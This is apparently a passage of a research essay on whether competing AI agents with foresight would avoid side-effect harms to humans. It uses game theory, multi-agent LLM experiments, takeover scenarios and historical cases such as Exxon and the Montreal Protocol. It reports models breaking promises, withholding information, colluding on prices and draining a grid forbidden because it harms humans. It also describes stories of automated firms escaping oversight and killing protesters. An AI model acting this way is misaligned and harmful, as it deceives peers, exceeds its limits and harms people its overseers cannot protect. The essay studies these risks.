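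Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution useful but too vague for regulators. They want an assessment of whether an AI system can create new copies, pass on changes, and generate variation, as well as what selects among the variants and how much access the system has to the outside world. Developers would also keep records of each system's ancestry, and no agent would be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

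Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they list are bans and requirements, such as isolating agents while they run and testing that they can be shut down, rather than numbers. Regulators could borrow a number from epidemiology, the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. At an average of 1.1, a thousand copies become about 117,000 after fifty generations, while at 0.9 only about five are left. Regulators could estimate this average in a closed test network, although an agent that recognised the test might behave differently there.

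### Can agents keep selection from changing them?

Foresight could make evolution faster. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the PNAS paper, notes that evolvable AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. But an agent that can redesign itself can also try to protect its goals, for example by checking whether a successor has the same goals before handing over to it.

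Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives several reasons why this might work. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems don't have to die. They could store exact records of their goals, correct copying errors, and restore an earlier state of any system that drifted.

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, two proponents of substrate-needs convergence, argue that no controller could prevent selection among machines forever. They reason that because hardware wears out, a self-sufficient population of machines must keep making new parts. The parts and the software on them vary, so selection can act on them. To stop this, a controller would have to notice each variant that was spreading, predict its effects on the world, compare those effects with its own goals, and correct them in time.

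Ellen and Landry think the number of possible effects grows far beyond what any controller can model. A thousand parts form about 500,000 pairs, but they can combine into more than $10^{300}$ groups. The controller itself consists of parts that change, so it would need a second controller to monitor it, and that one would need a third. Machines can tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, and making machine parts requires extreme conditions. Ellen and Landry conclude that uncorrected changes will eventually make the planet lethal to humans.

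Critics object that computers already correct errors extremely well. Suppose that a machine keeps three copies of a piece of data and trusts the majority, and that each copy has an independent chance $p$ of becoming corrupted before the next check. The majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx3p^2.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further. A controller could protect its own code this way, so it wouldn't need an endless series of other controllers.

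Ellen replies that this works for data that can be checked against a correct version. An AI system that keeps learning has to change, and comparing it with a stored copy can't show whether a new skill will cause harm when combined with everything else. The reply is fair, but it concedes that some data can be preserved, so an agent could keep a statement of its goals fixed for a very long time while its knowledge changes. The agent might still come to apply that statement differently in situations nobody had foreseen.

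Another critic notes that showing control has limits doesn't show that those limits matter in practice. The human body, for example, contains trillions of cells that divide, mutate and sometimes compete, and selection among them can cause cancer. Yet most bodies keep this in check for decades without tracking every effect of every cell, so incomplete control can evidently last a long time.

The weakest part of Ellen and Landry's case is the timescale. One critic expects a superintelligent system to resist drift so well that no effect would show before the Sun dies. Ellen thinks human extinction is at most hundreds of years away but admits to not having calculated the rate. The main evidence is a projection that, if energy use kept growing as it has, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That would be just as true if no machine ever evolved.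 If an AI economy can change the planet within twenty years, drift that takes centuries would come too late to make much difference.

### How quickly careful firms lose ground

Even if every agent kept its goals perfectly, selection could still change which goals are common. Careful agents might stay careful while reckless ones grow faster. Suppose that two firms start at the same size and that the reckless one doubles every year. The careful one pays for precautions and grows by a fraction $g$ instead. After $t$ years, the careful firm's size relative to its rival is

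$$\left(\frac{1+g}{2}\right)^t,\qquad\text{which falls to one half when}\qquad t=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\!\big(2/(1+g)\big)}.$$

| Careful firm's growth per year | Years until it is half its rival's size | Size relative to its rival after 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 138 | 93% |
| 95% | 27 | 70% |
| 90% | 14 | 49% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 23% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2% |

If data centres doubled their energy use every year, they would take fourteen years to release heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If care slows growth by one percentage point, careful firms would still be nearly as large as reckless ones by then, and would have the resources to monitor their rivals or pay for a clean-up. If care slows growth by 20 points, careful firms would control less than a fifth of the combined economy.

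A firm can fall behind its rival while still growing. The firm growing at 80 percent has grown almost fifty-fold by the time it is half its rival's size. It starts to shrink only when land, energy or customers run short and firms have to grow at each other's expense. The chemical firm from the earlier example is worse off than any firm in the table, because the clean process would cost more than its entire profit and leave it unable to grow.

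So how much a precaution costs a firm matters more than whether selection exists. Cheap precautions could survive a long period of competition, while expensive ones could disappear within a few years unless customers or laws offset the cost. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing for precautions that slow a firm down a lot and protect people who can't reward it. Precautions against harming outsiders may often fit this description.

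### Futures that almost nobody would choose

Assadi, who wrote the paper at the Center for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well fed and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but farming could support many more people on the same area of land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

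Stone Age people could plan, at least for their own families and communities. But they could not have made a worldwide agreement, so a group that foresaw the result could not have prevented it by refusing to farm. Farming is therefore a better precedent for an AI economy than cyanobacteria in one respect, because each participant had foresight even though foresight did not guide the process as a whole.

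Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Many separate powers could coordinate closely enough to restrain themselves, which depends on whether they can reach agreements about harms they share. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life for a long time because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

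A defensive advantage would do little against extinction caused as a side effect. An island can keep out farmers but not a gas that spreads through the atmosphere, so careful groups would have to stop reckless ones to survive. World government is also dangerous, as Assadi discusses, because a global tyranny might last much longer than a local one.

If competition is certain to win when all three conditions are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

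$$P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C\mid\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D\mid\text{no } G,\text{ no } C),$$

where $G$ stands for world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage. With illustrative probabilities of 70, 60 and 50 percent, the result is 21 percent. Assadi recommends no particular numbers, but the formula shows that somebody who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident of at least one of the conditions. It doesn't give the risk of extinction. Assadi treats that separately, and multiplies the result by the probability that humanity avoids extinction or a takeover by AI.

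The formula may overstate the power of competition. Assadi points out that many practices survive today even though they seem to disadvantage countries, such as strict limits on nuclear power. One explanation is that technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate them, since a practice that is a handicap now may be useful a few decades later. In an AI economy that doubled every year, a precaution that lowered a firm's growth by one percentage point would have to remain a handicap for 138 years before the firms using it fell to half their rivals' size. Technology would probably change what counts as a handicap many times before then. If the precaution lowered growth by 20 points, those firms would fall to half their rivals' size in less than seven years.

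## Does seeing a harm coming stop competing agents from causing it?

A group of agents can cause a harm that every one of them predicts and wants to avoid. Suppose that 100 automated firms can each take up an activity that earns the firm 1 (a million dollars, say) and does 20 of damage, spread equally over all 100 firms. Each firm then bears only 0.2 of the damage it causes. If $k$ of the other firms take up the activity, a firm ends with

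$$1-0.2(k+1)\ \text{if it joins in},\qquad -0.2k\ \text{if it refrains}.$$

Each firm does better by 0.8 if it joins in, whatever the others do, so they all join in. Each earns 1, loses 0.2 for each of the 100 firms taking part, and ends at −19. If all had refrained, each would have ended at zero.

A firm with a perfect forecast still causes the harm, because it knows that it will end at −19 if it goes ahead and at −19.8 if it alone refrains. The damage done by other firms is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, much as a poison that hurt both bacterial strains didn't affect the ratio between them. As a group, the firms therefore act as the cyanobacteria did, even though each firm foresees the result.

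A firm has less reason to stop a harmful activity when more firms share the damage. Suppose each of $n$ firms gains $b$ from an activity that does damage $D$, spread equally among them. Each proceeds as long as $b > D/n$, even though they all lose if everyone proceeds and $D > b$. If $b = 1$ and $D = 20$, two firms would each bear 10 of the damage they caused and would stop without any agreement. With more than 20 firms, none has a reason to stop by itself. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, raise this worry about AI assistants, which could serve their own users competently and still produce a bad result for everyone.

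### Ways out of the trap

Unlike bacteria, firms that foresee the loss can negotiate. The simplest option is to talk, which is enough when the agents want the same thing and only need to know one another's plans. The firms around the lake in the earlier example, for instance, needed to know that the others were using the same rule. Among the 100 firms, though, talking isn't enough, because a firm that has promised to refrain still gains 0.8 by breaking its promise.

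AI models do break such promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) includes a game in which three agents announce their catches before fishing from a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish. In one case Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, saw that the others had caught nothing, and took five. In another it announced two and took none because it didn't trust the others' figures. The second broken promise made the lake safer, so counting lies overstates the damage, but the other agents couldn't rely on either announcement. Models can also fail to cooperate when they have no reason to cheat. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models were told to maximise the group's success and lost nothing by sending information, yet some withheld what their teammates needed.

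An enforceable agreement changes the payoffs. If 99 firms sign and one stays out, the outsider earns 0.8 while each signatory loses 0.2, so every firm would prefer to be the outsider. The firms can remove that incentive with a clause that voids the agreement unless all 100 sign. If one firm refuses, every firm loses 19, so signing is the better choice.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate contracts in a board game. Two players crossed a grid of red and blue squares, and each held chips of only one colour, so on many boards at least one of them needed the other's help. In one version, the contract was turned into a short piece of code that transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player who didn't have enough chips to keep the promise scored zero. Contracts improved cooperation beyond what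 ordinary trading achieved. Wyse and colleagues note that some economists hope AI agents will make bargaining so cheap that custom agreements become routine. But they think promises alone may be worth less from AI agents than from people, because anyone can start and shut down an agent at will, and it may have no lasting reputation to lose.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, all six models tested consistently refused to cooperate when they played only once. The researchers then let the models play repeatedly, see one another's records, hand the decision to a mediator whose rules were public, or sign contracts with payments attached. Contracts and mediators worked best. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more profitable models spread, cooperation under these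 arrangements rose. Competition therefore doesn't have to favour selfish behaviour, provided the agreements hold.

For agreements to hold, somebody has to detect violations. If an inspector catches a cheating firm with probability $q$ and fines it $F$, cheating stops paying when

$$qF > 0.8.$$

An inspector who catches one cheat in ten needs a fine above 8 to deter cheating. AI agents might be easier to inspect than people, because they can show one another the programs they run. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs that read each other's code before acting can reach outcomes ordinary players can't, such as reliable cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. However, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*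 (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of code-reading programs in which the analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A large language model is also much harder to read than a short program, and a firm could show one program and run another.

Firms that meet repeatedly can do without fines if they threaten to resume the activity as soon as anyone cheats. Let $\delta$ be the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating gains 0.8 now and costs 19 in every later round, so the threat works when

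$$0.8 \le \frac{19\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when } \delta \ge 0.04.$$

Even very impatient firms would pass this test. But the test assumes that everyone notices the cheating and that the same firms keep meeting, and Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repetition deteriorated drastically when the models' partners kept changing. Punishing cheaters would also be a strange way to protect an atmosphere, because the punishment is more damage, and if the first round of damage were irreversible, the firms would have nothing left to threaten.

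Merging requires no promises. An owner of six of the 100 firms bears 1.2 of the damage each one does, which is more than the activity earns, so the owner shuts it down in all six. But the merger gains each of those six firms only 0.2, while every firm outside gains 1.2 from the cleaner air, so firms would rather let others merge, unless one of them can buy up the rest. AI agents might find it easier than people to combine, since two could agree on a single successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. But a single owner of everything would be very hard for anyone else to control.

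### When the harm falls on someone else

Now suppose that the same activity harms only humans. The firms earn as much as before and do as much damage:

| | Damage falls on the firms | Damage falls on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if all carry on | −19 | +1 |
| Each firm, if all stop | 0 | 0 |
| All humans, if all firms carry on | 0 | −2,000 |
| Everyone together, if all firms carry on | −1,900 | −1,900 |

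The total loss is the same, but the firms now have no reason to stop. An agreement to stop would have raised each firm from −19 to zero in the first case, but would lower each from 1 to zero in the second. Even firms that are excellent at negotiating, monitoring and punishing would have no use for these skills here. Agreement among the agents removes shared harm because all of them gain from it, but they have no reason to agree to remove outsider harm.

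The theory behind *CoopEval* has the same limit. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of their arrangements can sustain outcomes that every player prefers to the one they would otherwise reach. This result doesn't cover sparing victims who aren't players, because the players would not all prefer that outcome.

Many harms would fall on both the firms and the humans. Let $s$ be the share of the damage that the firms bear. A binding agreement among all the firms is worth signing if $20s > 1$, or when they bear more than 5 percent of the damage. If the chemical firm's gas slightly corroded machines as well as killing people, selfish machines might ban it, which would save the humans too. If the firms bear less than 5 percent, better coordination among them does not help the humans.

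Coordination among insiders can even make outsiders worse off. The clearest evidence comes from AI agents that set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research by Fish and colleagues on whether such agents end up charging more than a competitive market would allow, even when nobody designed them to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models do collude across many wordings of their instructions, although the collusion weakens when some agents are less patient than others. By colluding, sellers avoid undercutting one another, and customers pay higher prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a subtler case in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers without any explicit agreement.

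Outsiders can sometimes prevent the harm by paying the firms. Humans who stand to lose 2,000 could offer each firm slightly more than 1 to stop, at a total cost of little more than 100, but only if they have that much. With only 60, they could pay off fewer than 60 firms and would still lose over 800 to the rest. They would also have to pay again in every round, and a firm might start a harmful activity to be paid to stop.

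The usual remedies for harm to outsiders are liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards, and regulation, which restricts the activity beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to an actor, and recommends keeping records that link each AI agent's decisions to the actions that followed. A gas that mixes in the air would be difficult to trace, and tracing it would help only if a court could make automated firms pay the victims.

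A firm that gave human losses more than 5 percent of the weight it gave its own profits would stop without any agreement, because stopping would spare humans the full 20. Firms that care only about themselves can keep causing a harm they all share, even when they foresee it perfectly. But harm of this simple kind to outsiders continues only if the firms care very little about them or can't afford to act on their concern.

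### Stories of automated firms crowding people out

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how an economy might cause such harm. In the first of its several stories, software that helps managers improves until it replaces them. Companies that don't automate lose business to those that do. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without any human company. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, their facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, which humans need and machines don't, gradually run out.

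Critch then changes who does what. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments keep pace for a while and demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom, so stricter countries give way. In the fastest version, it takes little more than a year to develop factories that can each be assembled in about six hours and then build five more a day. All the versions end the same way, and Critch uses this to argue that competitive pressure to produce doesn't depend on any particular company. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

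This explains why fixing a single AI system might not be enough, but it doesn't show that the pressure is strong enough to kill everyone. Critch wrote all the versions, so the fact that they end the same way isn't independent evidence for that ending.

The 2025 version by Critch and Tsimerman adds politics. Humanoid robots become common in 2027, and many people see them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights and let them stand for office. By 2030 robots produce and buy most goods, and humans are a minority of both customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food on it. Humans protest, and machines kill some of the violent protesters, but most people starve within a few years of the end of farming. The robots must know what is happening, because the protesters are telling them.

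The story's dates look early. It has robots making up about 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027. In a city of ten million people, that means roughly 200,000 robots, or two-fifths of the humanoids the whole world could build in a year with the current supply of precision gears. But a delay of ten or twenty years wouldn't affect the logic.

### Would firms that serve their owners do this?

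The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the discussion of the 2021 stories, that firms which serve their owners wouldn't behave this way. Even if such a firm automated everything, traded mainly with other automated firms and reinvested nearly all its earnings, the proceeds would still belong to its owners, who want to go on living and could have it spend some of the money on food and clean air. If oxygen were running short, machines working for humans would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the firms in the stories are failing to do what their owners want, and that the best remedy is to build AI that does.

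Critch replied that the failure could come gradually. At first a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is making the decisions the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back, but none can stop first without falling behind. The boards are in the same trap as the 100 firms, and they all neglect oversight. Christiano answered that if an executive keeps its board content while its actions lead to the board's death, that is a central example of the failure alignment research is trying to prevent.

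They also disagree about the price of looking after people. Critch expects firms that only accumulate resources to outcompete firms that want anything else. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99 percent of income and one owner reinvests only 95 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimates, that owner's share has fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is even smaller, because the owner keeps

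$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1}\approx 69\%$$

of the original share. Spending 4 percent more of a rapidly growing income on human needs would be plenty to keep the owner alive. The calculation supports Christiano as long as care costs only a few percent. It doesn't cover the chemical firm, whose clean process costs more than its whole profit.

If firms are loyal to human owners, outsider harm becomes shared harm again, because harming humans hurts the people the firms work for. This gives the firms a reason to reach an agreement, but they still have to reach it. Another participant expected them to, mostly through governments, and argued that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident and, before the 44 percent estimate, put at least a 10 percent chance on human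 extinction this century through a race in which rival cultures gradually give up control of their technology.

Foresight protects owners better than it protects people who own nothing. Suppose that the owners of the 100 firms are 1 percent of humanity and that the damage falls equally on everyone. The owners together then bear only 0.2 of the 20 in damage that each activity causes. That is less than the activity earns, so even a perfect agreement among them wouldn't stop it. Firms loyal to their owners are still unlikely to kill everyone, because the owners would hardly accept their own deaths for a profit. But the firms might kill nearly everyone if the owners could afford sealed buildings and private farms.

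Christiano's argument also depends on humans remaining the owners. In the 2025 story, robots are legal persons who keep their earnings, and only a tiny fraction of people still own machines that matter to the economy, so few firms have a human owner to be loyal to. To apply the objection there, one has to ask why people with loyal AI advisers would have given away their property and votes in the first place.

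### AI agents sharing a resource

Researchers can test part of this argument by giving a group of AI agents a shared resource and watching whether they ruin it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A group survives if it avoids collapse for 12 months.

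GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, with a survival rate of 53 percent. Most of the models never survived. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent, and almost two-thirds of what the agents said was negotiation. GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33 percent when a selfish newcomer joined four agents after they'd had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. Piatti and colleagues blame most of the failures on the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of greed on the group. The groups did significantly better when each agent was prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

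Those models are long out of date, and newer ones often do much better when they are equals. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool worth $120 that doubled after each round, up to the same limit. In some games one of the four moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take at most $30, like everyone else, while a "king" could take everything left. In the last variant the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Over five runs each, these shares of the groups lasted all 12 rounds:

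| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The boss and the king differ only in the $30 limit, yet GPT-5 kept the pool from collapsing in every run with the limit and in none without it. The collapse cut the group's total earnings by about four-fifths. The king also lived off the pool, so it shared the harm. If a dominant agent can ruin a resource it depends on, foresight is a poor safeguard for people whose survival the agent doesn't need.

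In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues distinguished bad forecasting from conflicting interests. Four copies of a model each tried to maintain their own electricity supply. They could store power, reduce their use, or draw on a shared, renewable reserve, but they couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could renew as fast as they needed power. When demand exceeded the maximum rate of renewal by 20 percent, all three drew the reserve below the level at which it renewed fastest within five to seven rounds, and later ran short of power.

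The researchers also calculated that ideal planners would have kept the reserve going even if they cared only about their own supply and gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before. Selfishness alone can't explain the collapse. The models acted like planners who cared far less about the future, so better foresight or more patience could help prevent this kind of harm. These models were fairly small, though, and stronger ones might plan better.

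In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents that shared a fishery and could propose and vote on binding laws, written as short programs. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them. This improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, the share rose from zero without laws to 2.5 percent with them.

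The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. When replayed, one such law passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 percent of the time if the removal would come only in a future crisis. This is worrying because the victims of side effects are usually unnamed and distant. A shared reserve of money helped more than laws alone, raising survival in the scarce fishery to 27.5 percent, mostly with all five members still in the group.

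Language models may show restraint in such games partly because they are acting out a familiar story, since the tragedy of the commons appears many times in their training data. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude agents held back for the good of the group and went bankrupt, although one agent's behaviour had no effect on another's. They followed the dilemma in the description and ignored the actual payoffs. The paper calls this result suggestive because the simulation contained no real dilemma to compare it with. Human groups also did better than groups of language models at preserving a shared orchard in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025). The human groups usually finished with apples still growing, whether or not they could talk, while the language models tended to use up everything.

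### An experiment with outsiders

In all of these resource games, the agents themselves suffer when the resource fails. Even in GovSim's pollution scenario, where factories foul a river, the damage falls on the factories that share the water. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) added human victims. Four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid for 10 units at a time. Their instructions stated that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, that tapping it caused direct harm to humans, and that it was forbidden.

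The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never tapped the grid, even when they were running out of power. Out of a possible 52 times per run, Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times when power was scarce and 19.7 times when every agent already had enough to survive. The instructions described the harm, so ignorance can't explain either figure, nor can scarcity explain the 19.7. In the scarce version, all four agents could have survived without the grid by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. But the models hardly ever shared power, and those that spared the humans often died.

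Mohammadi and Yavari then simulated guilt in two of the worst offenders. After an agent tapped the grid, it received a message describing remorse and an urge to make amends. In the scarce version, Qwen's average fell from 31.3 taps to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the agent also kept a memory of its guilt. Putting similar moral language in the initial instructions lowered the average only to 20.8, and some agents planned to tap the grid first and make amends later.

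These models are old, and newer ones may treat the humans better. But avoiding harm was easier in the experiment than in a real economy in one respect, because the instructions identified the victims and forbade harming them. An automated firm whose gas drifts across a continent might have to identify the victims itself, and there might be no rule against harming them.

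## What have people done about side effects they saw coming?

Some human companies have already been in the automated chemical firm's position, selling products that harmed people they never met even though their own scientists had predicted the harm. Their record is better evidence about economic agents with foresight than a simulated fishery, because the money and the damage were real and the decisions stretched over decades. The results vary widely. People almost entirely stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they burned increasing amounts of fossil fuel after learning that it would warm the planet. They nearly exterminated the blue whale before they stopped hunting it.

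### An oil company with good forecasts

In July 1977 the scientist James Black told the management committee of Exxon, the American oil company, that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then set up its own climate research programme. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's predictions with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Exxon scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners.

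On average, the projections had the world warming by 0.20°C per decade. Independent scientists of the period had predicted 0.19°C. Between 63 and 83 percent of Exxon's projections agreed with later observations, depending on the measure and on whether one counts scenarios from the same graph separately. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score,

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{E_{\text{projection}}}{E_{\text{no change}}},$$

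where $E_{\text{projection}}$ is the typical error of the projection and $E_{\text{no change}}$ is the error of simply predicting that temperatures would stay the same. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent, so their errors were a little over a quarter as large as those of a forecast of no warming. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

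The company's scientists also estimated that man-made warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced its detection in 1995.

Exxon's public statements differed from its own projections. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that climate science was too uncertain to support reasonable predictions or drastic measures. Exxon had projected in 1982 that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would cause 1.3°C more warming than 450, but Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ, because the models weren't good enough.

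ExxonMobil, as the company became in 1999, replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 judgment in which a New York court cleared it of fraud and praised the diligence of its staff. But that case was about whether the company had misled investors over how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, so it hardly bears on what the company told the public about the science. Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral either, since both disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Still, the projections are in public archives, one of them provided by ExxonMobil itself, and anyone can compare them with measured temperatures.

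It is harder to say how much the company's leaders believed. The 1982 projection circulated widely among managers, but a staff scientist's graph doesn't prove that the board accepted it. The projections were also about temperature, and no one could tell from a forecast of 0.2°C per decade how many people would lose a harvest or a home. Exxon's researchers published some of their best work, so the science wasn't secret, and governments with equally good forecasts did little for decades.

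The test from the first section asks whether an agent predicts a harm, has a reason to avoid it, and can afford to act. Exxon predicted the harm. It could plausibly have said that it couldn't afford to act, because if it had stopped selling oil, its customers would have bought from somebody else. That would explain why it went on selling oil, but not why it cast doubt on the science. A company that wanted to stop but couldn't do so alone would have welcomed a limit on all oil companies, because the limit would have removed the fear of losing customers to rivals.

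The better explanation is that a limit would have shrunk the whole industry, while most of the damage fell on other people, many of them not yet born. Because the company could predict warming accurately, it could also predict laws that would reduce its profits, and it had years to oppose them. Foresight may therefore make an agent that is indifferent to harm more dangerous, because it can anticipate the restraints as well as the harm.

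The oil industry acted on climate forecasts when its own property was at stake. In the 1990s, Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian affiliate owned a gas field off Nova Scotia, and the engineers planning it allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise.

### How countries saved the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed to make refrigerators safer when chemists developed them in the late 1920s. Earlier refrigerators had used gases that could poison or burn people, and CFCs did neither. Companies sold them for more than forty years, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, before anyone saw the danger.

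In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gas would go. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, and the chlorine attacks the ozone that shields the surface from that light:

$$\mathrm{Cl+O_3\rightarrow ClO+O_2},\qquad \mathrm{ClO+O\rightarrow Cl+O_2}.$$

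The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland predicted the harm from chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. An AI agent would need the same kind of foresight to spot an unfamiliar danger before it appeared.

The prediction was right about the danger but missed the severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Models at the time predicted gradual thinning over the whole planet. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling by more than a third each spring. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extremely cold air over Antarctica. These reactions let chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

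Producers resisted at first. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence fell short. American consumers began avoiding spray cans within about a year of the prediction. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew, and industry formed a lobby in 1980 to fight further rules. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in the mid-1980s, when regulation seemed likely again. It endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

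Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments soon required a complete phase-out. Every country has now ratified it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

Agreement was easier because the industry was small. Five American companies made CFCs, and DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world market, so negotiators knew whom they had to persuade. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to earn money from the substitutes, which were harder to make and sold for more. Oil companies, by contrast, sell little besides fossil fuels.

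The harm also fell on the countries that had to decide. Thinner ozone causes more skin cancer, especially among people with pale skin, and the richest producing countries had many of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than a trillion dollars in benefits, even if no other country took part. In the earlier game, a firm stopped without any agreement when its own share of the damage exceeded its gain. The United States was in that position by this estimate, with benefits more than 40 times the cost.

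Countries could still stay out of the treaty and take over the CFC business, so the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less profitable. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029.

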